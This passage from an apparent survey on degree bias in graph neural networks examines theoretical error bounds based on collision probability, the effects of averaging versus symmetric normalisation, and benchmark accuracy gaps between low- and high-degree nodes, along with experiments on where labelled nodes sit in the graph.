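The squares come from the rule for the variance of a weighted sum. Since the features are independent, the variance of the l-hop term is the sum of each node's variance times its squared weight. If no node's variance exceeds $M$, the total is at most $M\alpha_i^{(l)}$. The terms for different distances can be correlated because the same node may appear in several of them, but the variance of a sum of L + 1 terms is never more than L + 1 times the sum of their variances. Combining these steps gives the second theorem:

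$$R_i \geq \frac{\Big(\sum_{l=0}^{L} \beta_i^{(l)}\Big)^2}{M\,(L+1)\,\sum_{l=0}^{L} \alpha_i^{(l)}}$$

With one layer, the effect of degree is explicit. A walk of no steps always ends where it began, so $\alpha_i^{(0)} = 1$. A walk of one step ends at each of the node's $d$ neighbours with probability $1/d$, so $\alpha_i^{(1)} = d \times 1/d^2 = 1/d$. Suppose the squared homogeneity divided by $M$ is 8 for every node. Then $R_i$ is at least $8/(2(1 + 1/d))$, which gives these bounds:

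| Degree | Lower bound on R | Upper bound on the chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 3.33 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 3.64 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 3.96 | 0.20 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first few edges. Beyond that, variation in the node's own features limits the bound, and extra neighbours don't reduce that variation.

A modest difference in homogeneity can cancel the advantage of a higher degree. If homogeneity were 26% weaker for the node with ten neighbours, its bound would rise to 0.33, the same as for the node with one neighbour. Subramonian and colleagues use this effect to explain why they saw no degree bias on their two heterophilic Wikipedia networks.

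With two layers, degree alone no longer determines the bound. Nodes u and w from the earlier example both have one neighbour, but u's neighbour has six neighbours and w's has two. A two-step walk can therefore end at six nodes if it starts from u, but only two if it starts from w. The collision probabilities over zero, one and two steps sum to 2.17 for u and 2.5 for w. If the squared homogeneity divided by $M$ is 15 for both, the bound is 0.30 for u and 0.33 for w.

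The hub may do no better than u. If its six neighbours again have no other links, a one-step walk from the hub can end at any of them, but every two-step walk returns to the hub. Its collision probabilities add up to 2.17, the same total as for u, although the hub has degree 6 and u has degree 1.

The theorem therefore links error to collision probability, and only the one-layer case gives a direct link to degree. Subramonian and colleagues tried to extend the link to deeper models but could not isolate the effect of a node's own degree. They instead measured real networks and found that nodes with higher degrees generally had lower collision probabilities. They regard collision probability as more fundamental than degree.

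### How the filter changes the form of the disadvantage

Under plain averaging, nodes with similar surroundings have the same average representation whatever their degree. The representations of low-degree nodes vary more, so a larger share of them end up on the wrong side of a class boundary by chance.

Symmetric normalisation gives a different picture. Each entry of its filter is the random-walk probability multiplied by $\sqrt{d_i/d_j}$, so the node's own degree becomes a common factor:

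$$(P_{\mathrm{sym}}^l)_{ij} = \sqrt{\frac{d_i}{d_j}}\,(P_{\mathrm{rw}}^l)_{ij}$$

The factor $\sqrt{d_i}$ multiplies both the average of $m_i$ and its standard deviation, so it cancels out of $R_i$. The third theorem therefore has the same form as the second, except that homogeneity and collision probability both give less weight to high-degree nodes.

As an example, the table compares a node with one neighbour to a node with nine. Every neighbour has degree 4 and belongs to the same class as the node it is connected to. The table covers only the neighbours' messages, in units where one neighbour's features have an average distance of 1 from the boundary and a standard deviation of 1.

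| | Averaging, degree 1 | Averaging, degree 9 | Symmetric, degree 1 | Symmetric, degree 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the boundary | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Distance divided by standard deviation | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Predictions for the low-degree node are equally poor with either filter, but for different reasons. Its messages vary more with averaging, while symmetric normalisation leaves it nearer the decision boundary. A correction that only evened out the variance would therefore help only with averaging.

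Subramonian and colleagues expect low-degree nodes to vary less than high-degree nodes under symmetric normalisation, because the standard deviation contains the factor $\sqrt{d_i}$. In the table, the two variances are equal because averaging over more neighbours cancels that factor. Their measurements on the homophilic networks are consistent with both accounts, since low-degree nodes had a smaller or comparable variance.

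They did not prove a separate result for attention, but they suggest that the averaging result may carry over when the model assigns less attention to low-degree nodes, since attention weights also sum to one.

### Slower learning for low-degree nodes

The fourth theorem concerns training. A GNN usually learns by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights by a small step to reduce the loss. For a linearised model with the symmetric filter, the change in node i's loss at step t satisfies

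$$\big|\ell_{t+1}(i) - \ell_t(i)\big| \leq \sqrt{d_i}\;\cdot\;\sqrt{2}\,\eta\,\lVert \epsilon_t \rVert \sum_{l=0}^{L} \big\lVert \tilde{\chi}_i^{(l)} \big\rVert$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\epsilon_t$ contains the model's current errors on the labelled nodes used in that step, and $\tilde{\chi}_i^{(l)}$ measures how similar the features around node i are to the features around those labelled nodes.

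In one training step, a node's loss can change by at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the change in its scores. The change in scores is the change in weights multiplied by the features the node has gathered through message passing. The change in weights is the same for every node, but the symmetric filter scales the gathered features by $\sqrt{d_i}$, where $d_i$ is the node's degree. All else being equal, the limit on how much the loss can change in each step is four times as high for a node of degree 16 as for a node of degree 1.

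The corresponding result for plain averaging has no factor of $\sqrt{d_i}$, but it keeps the similarity term. The model may still learn slowly on a node whose neighbourhood has little in common with those of the labelled nodes, and this happens more often with low-degree nodes because their neighbourhoods are smaller.

This is again an upper bound, and it applies to increases in loss as well as decreases. Subramonian and colleagues overstate the result in their slides, where they call it a proof that GNNs reduce the loss on low-degree nodes more slowly. In the paper, they claim only that some GNNs may do so. Their experiments support this weaker claim. With the symmetric filter, the loss fell faster for the 100 highest-degree nodes than for the 100 lowest-degree nodes on all eight networks. With averaging, it also generally fell faster for high-degree nodes, except on the Wikipedia networks.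 The factor of $\sqrt{d_i}$ cannot explain the result with averaging, which probably reflects the similarity term.

Slow learning matters most when training stops early, for example because the network is very large. With enough training, all three kinds of filter reached the highest training accuracy that message passing allows. Subramonian and colleagues calculated this maximum with the Weisfeiler–Leman test, which groups together nodes that no message-passing model can tell apart. A model achieves the maximum by predicting the most common label in each group, which was often enough for nearly 100% accuracy.

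### Which explanations gain support

Subramonian and colleagues count five of the eleven explanations as supported and three as doubtful. Their analysis does not cover the other three, which concern uneven classes among low-degree training nodes, the chance that a node has a label, and sampling. The case for some of the five supported explanations is weaker than for others.

The most popular explanation, that low-degree nodes have too little information around them, gains the most support from the theorems, and collision probability makes it precise. The idea that high-degree nodes cluster more tightly or are easier to separate also fits the theorems, although under the symmetric filter the better separation comes from distance rather than tight clustering.

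The theorems also show that same-class neighbours lower the bound, but whether high-degree nodes have a larger share of such neighbours varies between networks and is not something the theorems prove.

The explanation based on nearby labels has informal support. Subramonian and colleagues say that homogeneity becomes more negative when the nodes around i were in the training set, because a model usually classifies those nodes correctly by a wide margin. But in their formula a neighbour's contribution depends only on its class, so once training has fixed the weights, a labelled neighbour counts the same as an unlabelled one of the same class. Experiments that move the labels are a better test of the explanation.

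The training result only partly supports the claim that high-degree nodes dominate training, because it concerns how fast a node's own loss can change rather than how much the node affects the whole model. Kang and colleagues, who made the claim about gradients, designed RawlsGCN to counter this dominance.

Of the doubtful explanations, the one about indistinct representations is the weakest, because the models could fit almost all the training labels. The evidence against depth as a cause is less strong. Subramonian and colleagues found degree bias in models with three layers, so it does not require a very deep model, but more layers could still make it worse. They also argue that very deep models make all representations similar, which would bring homogeneity closer to zero and so reduce the difference between nodes of different degrees.

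They also doubt that higher variance among high-degree nodes causes the bias. Under the symmetric filter, any extra variance comes with a greater distance from the boundary. The conflicting explanations about clustering and variance could therefore both be accurate, each for a different filter.

### Limits of the bound

A higher upper bound on error for low-degree nodes does not mean that the model misclassifies them more often. For example, bounds of 0.33 at degree 1 and 0.22 at degree 10 are compatible with true error rates of 0.05 and 0.15. The bounds are loose because Cantelli's inequality allows for the worst possible distribution of scores and the second theorem gives only a minimum for $R_i$. Subramonian and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove a similar lower bound on error without further assumptions about the score distribution. They still describe the result as a proof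 that high-degree nodes tend to have a lower probability of misclassification, which the inequalities do not establish.

Assuming that features are normally distributed would close part of the gap. In a linear model, $m_i$ is then normal too, and its chance of being positive is exactly $\Phi(-\sqrt{R_i})$, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If $R_i$ equalled its minimum in the one-layer example, the true error would be 7.9% at degree 1 and 2.8% at degree 10. Both are far below the bounds but, like the bounds, the error is lower at degree 10 than at degree 1.

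The requirement that the model is right on average excludes some important cases. If most of a node's neighbours belong to another class, the average of $m_i$ may be positive, which means the model is wrong on average. Extra neighbours of the same kind then make an error more likely, because they reduce the variation that might have produced a correct answer by chance.

The assumption that features are independent is also doubtful. Papers that cite each other often share more vocabulary than their broad topic would predict. If the contributions of any two neighbours have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of an average over ten neighbours is 55% of the variance for one, instead of 10%. In the one-layer example, the bound at degree 10 would be 0.28 instead of 0.22. A higher degree would still help, but only about half as much.

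The proofs also treat the model's weights as fixed while the features vary. In practice, training fits the weights to some of those features, including those of test nodes near the labelled ones.

Linearity is the limitation the authors stress most. They checked their conclusions on three-layer models with the usual non-linear functions and found broadly the patterns the theorems predict. But they held out only 1,500 nodes of each network and trained on the rest, so about 65% of nodes in the citation network CiteSeer had labels. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about the more usual case, in which labels are scarce.

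### The dispute over stochastic block models

Much of the earlier theory assumes that graphs come from a stochastic block model. In the simplest version, two nodes share an edge with probability p if they belong to the same class and with probability q otherwise. A contextual block model also gives each node features, usually drawn from a normal distribution centred on the mean for the node's class.

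Subramonian and colleagues consider this a poor basis for a theory of degree bias. As the network grows, the degrees of nodes in the same class concentrate around a single value, which leaves little variation within the class for studying the effects of degree. In many real social networks, by contrast, degrees follow a power law.

The criticism fits some work well. For instance, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024) found that the benefit of message passing for separating classes depends on the square root of the network's average degree, not on a node's own degree.

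This criticism applies less well to two of the three papers that the survey credits with a theory of degree bias. Li and colleagues criticise the ordinary block model for the same reason, so they use a degree-corrected one, in which each node has its own tendency to form links. They proved that, among nodes whose tendency exceeds a threshold, averaging makes the two classes linearly separable with probability approaching one. The theorem does not cover nodes below the threshold, so it is one-sided in the same way as the later bounds.

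They were mainly interested in whole networks. They generated five artificial graphs, each with 5,000 nodes and an average degree of 30, and varied how unequally the edges were distributed. As the Gini coefficient of the degrees fell from 0.906 (very unequal) to 0.075 (nearly equal), a GCN's score rose from 0.798 to 0.948. The scores of a neural network that ignored the graph showed no clear trend. Since the scores cover all nodes together, they do not show which nodes gained.

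One theorem in *Is Homophily a Necessity for Graph Neural Networks?* describes how tightly representations gather around their class average as degree increases, without assuming a block model. Another assumes a block model in which an edge joins two nodes with probability $p$ if they share a class and $q$ if they don't. In this model, averaging over neighbours reduces a node's chance of error if its degree exceeds $(p+q)^2/(p-q)^2$. If 70% of edges join nodes of the same class, this threshold is 6.25.

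Degrees in a block model concentrate around their average when the expected degree grows with the network, but not when it stays fixed. If the expected degree is 400, the standard deviation is about 20, or 5% of the average. If it stays at 4, the average in Cora, about 9% of nodes have at most one neighbour and 5% have eight or more. Baranwal, Fountoulakis and Jagannath (2023) study this sparse case in *Optimality of Message-Passing Architectures for Sparse Graphs*. Degrees in their model vary enough to compare nodes with few and many neighbours, but the model has no real hubs, since a node with 40 edges would almost never occur.

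It also allows them to calculate the error of a one-layer GCN exactly, where Subramonian and colleagues could only bound it. For a node with $d^+$ neighbours in its own class and no more than that number, $d^-$, in the other, the chance of error is

$$\Phi\left(-\gamma\,\frac{1 + d^+ - d^-}{\sqrt{1 + d^+ + d^-}}\right)$$

where γ measures how clearly the features separate the classes. With γ = 1, a classifier that used only the node's own features would be wrong 15.9% of the time. The table applies the same calculation to a classifier that gives equal weight to the node and each of its neighbours, and averages over the neighbours' possible classes.

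| Chance that a neighbour shares the node's class | Error at degree 1 | Error at degree 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12.1% | 1.1% |
| 70% | 20.5% | 12.9% |
| 50% | 28.9% | 41.4% |

These are actual error rates, so in this simplified setting low-degree nodes err more often when neighbours are informative. At 70%, the node with one neighbour would do better without the graph, while the node with ten benefits from it, as the threshold of 6.25 suggests. At 50% the order reverses, because neighbours then carry no information about the node's class, and ten of them obscure its own features more than one does.

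A better classifier would avoid the reversal. Baranwal and colleagues derived the best possible classifier that uses only a node's local neighbourhood. When edges carry no information, it ignores them, and its error is 15.9% at every degree. When edges do carry information, it gives less weight to more distant nodes. Because it can disregard unhelpful neighbours, its expected error cannot rise as a node gains neighbours. But the error can fall, so some of the disadvantage of low-degree nodes would remain even with an ideal design.

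### Theory from 2025 and 2026

The closest successor to this work is by Hevapathige, Wijesinghe and Zehmakan (2025), in *Beyond Fixed Depth*. They use a contextual block model with two classes and plain averaging, and define the classification quality of a node as

$$Q = \frac{(1 + d^+ - d^-)^2}{d + 1}\cdot\frac{\Delta^2}{\sigma^2}$$

where $d$ is the node's degree, $\Delta$ is the distance between the average features of the two classes and $\sigma^2$ is the variance within a class. The first fraction is the square of the one in Baranwal and colleagues' formula, so the two analyses agree on what makes a node easy to classify.

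The formula takes the node's own neighbours as given, so it does not depend on whether other nodes have similar degrees. The main criticism of block models therefore mostly does not apply. The formula still assumes independent features and equal variance in both classes.

Hevapathige and colleagues distinguish nodes by the classes of their neighbours. If nearly all neighbours belong to the node's own class, signal quality grows in proportion to degree. If the classes are evenly balanced, quality falls as degree rises. If nearly all neighbours belong to the other class, quality is worst for low-degree nodes. A single neighbour from the other class completely cancels the node's own signal. Ten such neighbours produce a strong signal in the opposite direction, with about seven times the quality of the node's own features, and a model can learn to reverse it.

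A small change in the mix of a node's neighbours can determine whether averaging helps or harms. For a node with seven neighbours in its own class and three in the other, one round of averaging multiplies quality by 2.27. With six and four, it multiplies quality by 0.82. If every round had the same effect, two rounds would multiply quality by 5.2 in the first case and 0.67 in the second. Hevapathige and colleagues call this a simplification, since real representations become correlated after the first round. They conclude that different nodes need different numbers of rounds, which a model with one fixed depth cannot provide.

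Other recent proofs still ignore or average out differences in degree. *Does Homophily Help in Robust Test-time Node Classification?* (2025) first holds degree fixed and then relaxes this by using the average degree of each class. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) assumes that the expected degree grows without limit, and for one result replaces every node's degree with the expected degree. This replacement introduces an error proportional to the variance of the degrees divided by the square of their average, which is small in a dense block model but can be large in a network with hubs. The simplification may be reasonable for questions about calibration, but it removes the differences that a theory of degree bias has to explain.

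General theories of how GNNs perform on unseen nodes have a similar gap. *Different Statistical Perspectives for Understanding Generalisation in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) bounds the average error over all nodes in node classification, using the graph filter and how it interacts with the features. Keriven and Viegas (2026), in *A theory of inductive node-level generalization from a single large graph*, study models that train on one network and then make predictions on new ones. Their framework covers many random graphs, including block models, and also averages the error over nodes. An average error of 20% could mean 20% at every degree, or 25% for the three-quarters of nodes with the fewest edges and 5% for the rest.

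## Accuracy gaps measured on benchmark networks

On most benchmark networks, GNNs classify high-degree nodes more accurately than low-degree ones, but the size of the gap varies by network. In a 2026 comparison of twelve methods on eight networks, a graph attention network was 4 percentage points more accurate on high-degree nodes in one network and 21 points more accurate in another, but less accurate on high-degree nodes in two others. These measurements do not show that degree causes the gaps, because high-degree nodes also tend to differ from low-degree nodes in their class, the mix of classes around them and their distance from labelled nodes.

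### The first measurements

In *Investigating and Mitigating Degree-Related Biases in Graph Convolutional Networks*, Tang, Yao and colleagues (2020) trained GCNs on Cora, CiteSeer, Pubmed and Reddit, a network of online posts, and plotted the error rate against degree. Among nodes with few edges, the error rate fell markedly as degree rose.

In Cora, 96% of nodes have fewer than 11 edges, and in CiteSeer almost 98% do. A model's overall accuracy on these networks therefore mostly reflects its accuracy on low-degree nodes, and any accuracy figure for the best-connected nodes is based on a small sample.

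Tang and colleagues also found that high-degree nodes were much more likely to have a labelled neighbour. They gave this as one reason for the gap, together with a proof that high-degree nodes have more influence in an untrained GCN. But the same nodes had both more neighbours and a better chance of a labelled one, so the plots cannot separate the two effects.

### Loss by degree on eight networks

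Subramonian and colleagues measured loss on two citation networks, two co-authorship networks, two product networks and the two Wikipedia networks, Chameleon and Squirrel. For each network, they trained a three-layer model with each of the three common filters, using ten random seeds, and plotted the loss on 1,000 test nodes against degree. On the six homophilic networks, loss generally fell as degree rose with all three filters.

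These results suggest that a shortage of labels is not the only cause. Physics, one of the co-authorship networks, has 34,493 nodes, and all but 1,500 were in the training set. Even if a node had only one neighbour, there was about a 96% chance that the neighbour was labelled, yet low-degree nodes still tended to have higher loss.

The plots show loss rather than accuracy, and loss can vary with degree even when accuracy does not. Their error bars reflect only differences between training runs, such as the model's random starting weights. At high degrees, an average may depend on a handful of test nodes, and repeating the training does not reduce the uncertainty this causes.

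### Twelve methods compared

The 2026 comparison is part of GRL-Safety, the benchmark by Guo and colleagues. None of the methods was trained for fairness. Two, DeepWalk and Node2vec, learn from random walks along the edges and ignore node features. Three are the standard supervised GNNs. Two more, BGRL and GraphMAE, first learn representations without labels.

The other five are graph foundation models, which developers pretrain on several networks and then adapt to a new one. Their designs differ widely. OFA, for example, turns every task into link prediction by adding nodes that represent the possible classes, while LLaGA converts a node's neighbourhood into input for a language model.

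The table gives results for the graph attention network and for GIT, one of the foundation models. As before, the groups are the top and bottom 20% of test nodes by degree. Accuracies are percentages and gaps are percentage points.

| Network | What the model predicts | Attention network, high-degree | Attention network, low-degree | Attention network, gap | GIT, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Topic of a paper | 81.8 | 76.1 | +5.7 | +5.0 |
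| CiteSeer | Topic of a paper | 77.5 | 64.3 | +13.3 | +12.9 |
| Pubmed | Topic of a paper | 80.5 | 76.4 | +4.1 | +5.2 |
| WikiCS | Topic of a Wikipedia article | 84.2 | 73.2 | +11.0 | +12.5 |
| Elec-Computers | Category of a product | 85.8 | 64.3 | +21.5 | +20.3 |
| ElePhoto | Category of a product | 80.1 | 75.3 | +4.8 | +2.3 |
| AmazonRatings | Rating of a product | 39.6 | 45.7 | −6.1 | −8.1 |
| Tolokers | Whether a user was banned | 72.1 | 83.4 | −11.3 | −11.0 |

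The two methods have little in common, but their gaps on any one network are within about 2.5 points of each other, while the gaps on different networks vary far more. GFT, another foundation model, had a gap of 14.58 points on WikiCS, 3.62 on ElePhoto and −10.17 on AmazonRatings. Guo and colleagues conclude that the gap depends more on the graph than on the family of methods. They do not explain why the gap is so much larger on Elec-Computers than on ElePhoto, although both are networks of electronic products.

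Node features appear to make up for some of the missing edges. On Pubmed, DeepWalk had an accuracy gap of 15.7 points, compared with 4.1 for the attention network. DeepWalk uses only edges, so it has very little information about a node with one edge, while a GNN can also use the text of the paper that the node represents.

Small gaps should be interpreted with caution. Guo and colleagues report a standard deviation of about 1 point for the attention network's gap on Cora, but this covers only the variation between five training runs. Even if all 2,708 nodes in Cora were test nodes, each group would have only about 540, and the standard error from the choice of nodes alone would be about 2.5 points. A gap of 5.7 points would then be only a little more than twice its standard error.

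### Smaller gaps, better or worse predictions

No single method had the smallest gap on every network. The foundation model UniGraph2 had the smallest gap on Cora, BGRL on Pubmed, OFA on WikiCS and LLaGA on ElePhoto. All four methods are pretrained, but Cora, Pubmed and WikiCS were among the nine networks used for pretraining. The results on those three therefore do not show how pretrained models treat low-degree nodes in networks they were not pretrained on.

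A method can also have a small gap because it lowers accuracy on the nodes that would otherwise be predicted best, which is called levelling down. The next table compares the attention network with the method that had the smallest gap on each of three benchmark networks.

| Network | Method | Accuracy, high-degree | Accuracy, low-degree | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer | Attention network | 77.5 | 64.3 | +13.3 |
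| CiteSeer | OFA | 70.0 | 60.8 | +9.2 |
| Pubmed | Attention network | 80.5 | 76.4 | +4.1 |
| Pubmed | BGRL | 72.2 | 72.5 | −0.3 |
| Elec-Computers | Attention network | 85.8 | 64.3 | +21.5 |
| Elec-Computers | OFA | 83.2 | 73.3 | +9.9 |

On CiteSeer and Pubmed, the method with the smaller gap was less accurate for both groups. Someone whose paper has few citations would get more accurate predictions from the attention network, despite its larger gap. On Elec-Computers, by contrast, OFA was 9 points more accurate on low-degree nodes and lost less than 3 points on high-degree ones. Fairness methods should aim for this kind of improvement, although OFA was not designed to produce it.

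### Two networks where the gap reverses

All twelve methods were less accurate on high-degree nodes in both Tolokers and AmazonRatings. The reasons seem to differ.

In Tolokers, the nodes are users of a crowdsourcing platform, and the model predicts which of them were banned. GraphMAE scored 72.13% on high-degree nodes and 83.49% on low-degree nodes in every run, and GFT had the same two averages. Both models probably predicted "not banned" for almost every user. If so, the gap of −11.4 points only reflects the difference in ban rates, which were 28% for high-degree users and 17% for low-degree users, and is not evidence that the models had better information about low-degree users.

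Guo and colleagues found BGRL best at ranking users by their risk of a ban. Its accuracy was 4.0 points higher than this baseline on high-degree nodes but 0.9 points lower on low-degree nodes, so its learning mainly helped well-connected users, even though the gap in Tolokers is negative. The high-degree group had more room for improvement because it contained more banned users to find.

Predicting the same answer for everyone could also explain why GraphMAE appears fair with respect to education, the sensitive attribute in this dataset. Its rate of predicted bans differed by only 1.1 points between users with and without higher education, and its recall by 1.9 points.

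The reversal in AmazonRatings looks more genuine. DeepWalk, which used only the edges, was about 39% accurate on both groups. GraphSAGE, the most accurate method, reached 51.9% on low-degree products but only 44.6% on high-degree ones. The more accurate methods therefore improved most on low-degree products. A plausible reason is that products bought together need not have similar ratings, so extra neighbours may make a product's own description less useful for predicting its rating.

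### Training only on well-connected nodes

In the main comparison, the training data could include nodes of any degree. Guo and colleagues also ran a harder test on 13 networks, in which they trained each model on nodes from the top 60% by degree and tested it on the bottom 20%. They compared its accuracy on these low-degree nodes with its accuracy on better-connected nodes. A developer could create a similar situation in practice by training a model on established products and applying it to new ones.

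DeepWalk and Node2vec had the largest average drops in accuracy from better-connected to low-degree nodes across the six networks in the main results. On DBLP, a citation network, Node2vec's accuracy fell from 76.2% to 43.9%. GraphMAE had the smallest average drop, 6.75 points.

The drop in accuracy again varied widely between networks. GFT's accuracy dropped by 1.4 points on Pubmed, 12.3 on CiteSeer and 17.9 on arXiv, a much larger citation network. GraphSAGE's dropped by 2.2 points on a network of history books and 15.4 on a network of children's books. On the history books, every method that used features lost between 1.9 and 4.0 points, while DeepWalk and Node2vec, which don't use features, lost almost 10.

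On AmazonRatings, GraphSAGE was still more accurate on low-degree nodes, at 44.2% compared with 41.3%, even though it had trained on none of them. But its accuracy on low-degree nodes had been 51.9% in the main comparison. The two tests divide the nodes differently, so these figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that accuracy on low-degree nodes falls when similar nodes are left out of the training data.

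A drop in accuracy on this test could have two causes. Low-degree nodes may be harder to classify whatever the training data, and the model was not trained on any. Separating the causes would require a second model, trained on the same number of nodes from the full range of degrees and tested on the same low-degree nodes.

### Heterophily and mixed neighbourhoods

Subramonian and colleagues included Chameleon and Squirrel to test their theory on heterophilic networks. They mainly report no degree bias on either network, though elsewhere in the paper they describe performance as lower for high-degree nodes. They also cite a benchmark in which Liao and colleagues found lower performance for high-degree nodes under heterophily.

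The proposed explanation is that the neighbourhoods of high-degree pages in these networks do not indicate the correct class more strongly, so more links only give a more precise estimate of a signal that reveals little about the page.

If nearly all nodes link to the opposite class, a model can learn to reverse the signal from their neighbours. A network that mixes homophilic and heterophilic neighbourhoods is harder to learn. *Demystifying Structural Disparity in Graph Neural Networks* (2023) reports that homophilic networks normally contain a minority of nodes whose neighbours mostly belong to other classes, while heterophilic networks normally contain a minority whose neighbours mostly share their class. Suppose a class A node and a class B node both have neighbours mainly from class A. Their neighbourhood averages look alike and a GNN applies the same weights to both, so unless their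 own features distinguish them, it can classify only one correctly. Training favours the more common pattern, so the model is likely to misclassify nodes in the minority.

Low-degree nodes can end up in this minority by chance. Suppose that every edge in a homophilic network has an 80% chance of leading to a node of the same class, whatever the node's degree. The chance that most of a node's neighbours belong to other classes is then 20% for a node with one neighbour and about 2% for a node with nine. An accuracy gap between low-degree and high-degree nodes could therefore partly be a gap between nodes with untypical and typical neighbourhoods.

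Platonov and colleagues reported in 2023 that the Chameleon and Squirrel networks also contain duplicated nodes. If one copy is in the training set and the other in the test set, a model can classify the test node correctly by memorising its copy, without learning anything useful about other pages.

Subramonian and colleagues do not report removing duplicates. With their random split, a test node's copy would be in the training set about 34% of the time in Chameleon and 71% of the time in Squirrel. If copies also share the same neighbours, they have the same degree, so this leak would lower the measured loss most at the degrees where duplicates are most common. That could hide a degree gap or create one, depending on which degrees those are. The results on these two networks are therefore weak evidence about heterophily, and the same caution applies to Liu and colleagues' fairness measurements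 on Chameleon. The reversal on AmazonRatings does not depend on these duplicates because it is a separate dataset.

### Other differences between high-degree and low-degree nodes

A difference in class mix between high-degree and low-degree nodes can produce an accuracy gap even if degree has no effect. Suppose a model correctly classifies 90% of nodes in class A and 60% in class B, whatever their degree. If 70% of high-degree nodes but only 30% of low-degree nodes belong to class A, the model is 81% accurate on high-degree nodes and 69% accurate on low-degree nodes. The head–tail gap is 12 points, but the equal opportunity gap is zero because it compares nodes within each class.

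Differences between classes may explain part of the accuracy gap between low-degree and high-degree nodes. Subramonian and colleagues note that low-degree nodes in CiteSeer are concentrated in a few classes, and CiteSeer also has one of the larger gaps in Guo and colleagues' results. Reporting accuracy by both class and degree would show how much of the gap remains among nodes of the same class.

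None of the three sets of measurements includes a neural network that ignores the edges. Such a model would show whether low-degree nodes are harder to classify from their features alone, for example because obscure products have shorter descriptions. If its accuracy gap were the same as a GNN's, message passing could not be the main cause, whereas a much smaller gap would make the edges the more likely source.

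Comparing nodes that match in class and local homophily would remove two of the alternative explanations. Closeness to labelled nodes is harder to match, because a node with more edges almost always has more routes to a label. But researchers choose which nodes to label, so they can change which ones they label while leaving every edge in place.

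## Experiments that vary which nodes are labelled

When only a few nodes have labels, GNNs tend to be more accurate on nodes close to a labelled one. Researchers have argued in several studies that this closeness predicts accuracy better than degree does. But a node with more edges is usually closer to a label, so the two explanations overlap. The evidence suggests that degree affects accuracy partly through closeness to labels, and that this closeness matters most when labels are scarce.

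### Distance from the labelled nodes

In *Subgroup Generalization and Fairness of Graph Neural Networks*, Ma, Deng and Mei (2021) considered a GNN that combines the features around each node and passes these aggregated features to an ordinary neural network. Two nodes with similar aggregated features get similar predictions. If they also have similar chances of belonging to each class, a model that is right about a labelled node by a wide margin will usually be right about unlabelled nodes with similar aggregated features.

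The distance from a group of test nodes $V_m$ to the labelled nodes $V_0$ is

$$\epsilon_m = \max_{j \in V_m}\, \min_{i \in V_0}\, \lVert g_i - g_j \rVert$$

where $g_i$ is the aggregated features of node i. The formula finds the closest labelled node for each test node, then takes the largest of these distances in the group. With high probability, the model's expected error on the group satisfies

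$$\mathrm{Error}(V_m) \leq \hat{\mathcal{L}}_0^{\gamma} + O\big(cK\epsilon_m + r\big)$$

Here $\hat{\mathcal{L}}_0^{\gamma}$ is the share of labelled nodes that the model fails to classify correctly by a margin of γ, $K$ is the number of classes, and $c$ limits how quickly class probabilities change with the aggregated features. The remainder $r$ shrinks as more nodes are labelled, but the term $cK\epsilon_m$ shrinks only if some of the added nodes are closer to the group.

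Like the bounds on error by degree, this is an upper limit, so a higher value need not mean more errors. The proof also assumes that every labelled node has its own set of nearby test nodes and that these sets are equal in size. This assumption is least plausible when labels are unevenly spread, which is also when a large accuracy gap is most likely. The theorem does not cover the GCN or the graph attention network, because they alternate between combining features and transforming them.

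Ma and colleagues nevertheless included both in their experiments, along with two models closer to the theory, SGC and APPNP. They labelled 20 random nodes per class in Cora, CiteSeer and Pubmed, sorted 1,000 test nodes into five equal groups by distance, and averaged the results over 40 trials. Accuracy fell with distance for every model on every network, except APPNP on Cora. It showed a similar trend when they grouped nodes by the shortest path to a labelled node, but mostly no clear trend when they grouped them by degree or three other measures of centrality.

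The result for degree is hard to reconcile with Tang and colleagues' finding that error fell markedly as degree rose on the same three networks. The grouping may be part of the reason, because many nodes in these networks have the same degree, and dividing the nodes into five equal groups separates some of these arbitrarily. But shortest-path distance also takes only a few values, and it still showed a trend.

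Ma and colleagues also tested a neural network that ignores the edges, a control missing from the benchmark measurements by degree. Its accuracy also fell with distance from the labelled nodes, probably because nodes near each other tend to have similar features. They then added independent noise to every node's features to weaken this similarity. The trend persisted for all four GNNs, but for the network without edges it disappeared on Cora and Pubmed and weakened on CiteSeer. Similar features therefore cannot fully explain why GNNs do better near labelled nodes.

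### Moving the labels to well-connected nodes

With random labelling, which nodes are near a label varies only by chance. In another experiment, Ma and colleagues chose most of the labelled nodes by their centrality. They picked one class as the "dominant" class and took 15 of its 20 labelled nodes from the most central 10% of nodes. For every other class, they took 15 of the 20 from the least central 10%. They kept the edges, the features and the number of labels per class the same.

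The GNNs wrongly assigned many more nodes to the dominant class than they did with random labelling. The network that ignored the edges showed no similar trend. The pattern held in almost all settings when each class in Cora, CiteSeer and Pubmed was made dominant in turn.

This probably happens because message passing makes the aggregated features of many test nodes similar to those of a labelled hub, so the hub's class influences predictions for all of them. The result is direct evidence that the position of labels affects a GNN's errors, but it concerns errors by class and does not show how accuracy changes for low-degree nodes when a label moves closer to them.

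### The label proximity score

Shortest-path distance takes account only of the nearest labelled node. A node one step from a single label gets the same value as a node one step from ten. Han, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Label Position Bias in Graph Neural Networks*, therefore proposed the label proximity score, which counts every labelled node and every path to it:

$$\mathrm{LPS} = P\,T\,\mathbf{1}, \qquad P = \big(I - (1-\alpha)\tilde{A}\big)^{-1}$$

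$\tilde{A}$ is the symmetric graph filter without self-edges, $T$ is a matrix that keeps only the labelled nodes, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. A node's score is therefore the sum of its entries in $P$ for the labelled nodes.

The inverse can be written as a sum over walks of every length:

$$P = I + (1-\alpha)\tilde{A} + (1-\alpha)^2\tilde{A}^2 + \dots$$

Each extra step multiplies a walk's contribution by 1 − α, so a smaller α gives distant labels more weight. $P$ is a form of personalised PageRank, which measures how close each node is to a given starting node.

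For example, in a path of three nodes with only the left end labelled and α = 0.5, the scores from left to right are 1.17, 0.47 and 0.17. Both ends have degree 1, but the left end scores seven times as high as the right. If the middle node is labelled instead, both ends score 0.47, so the right end's score almost triples with no change to its edges.

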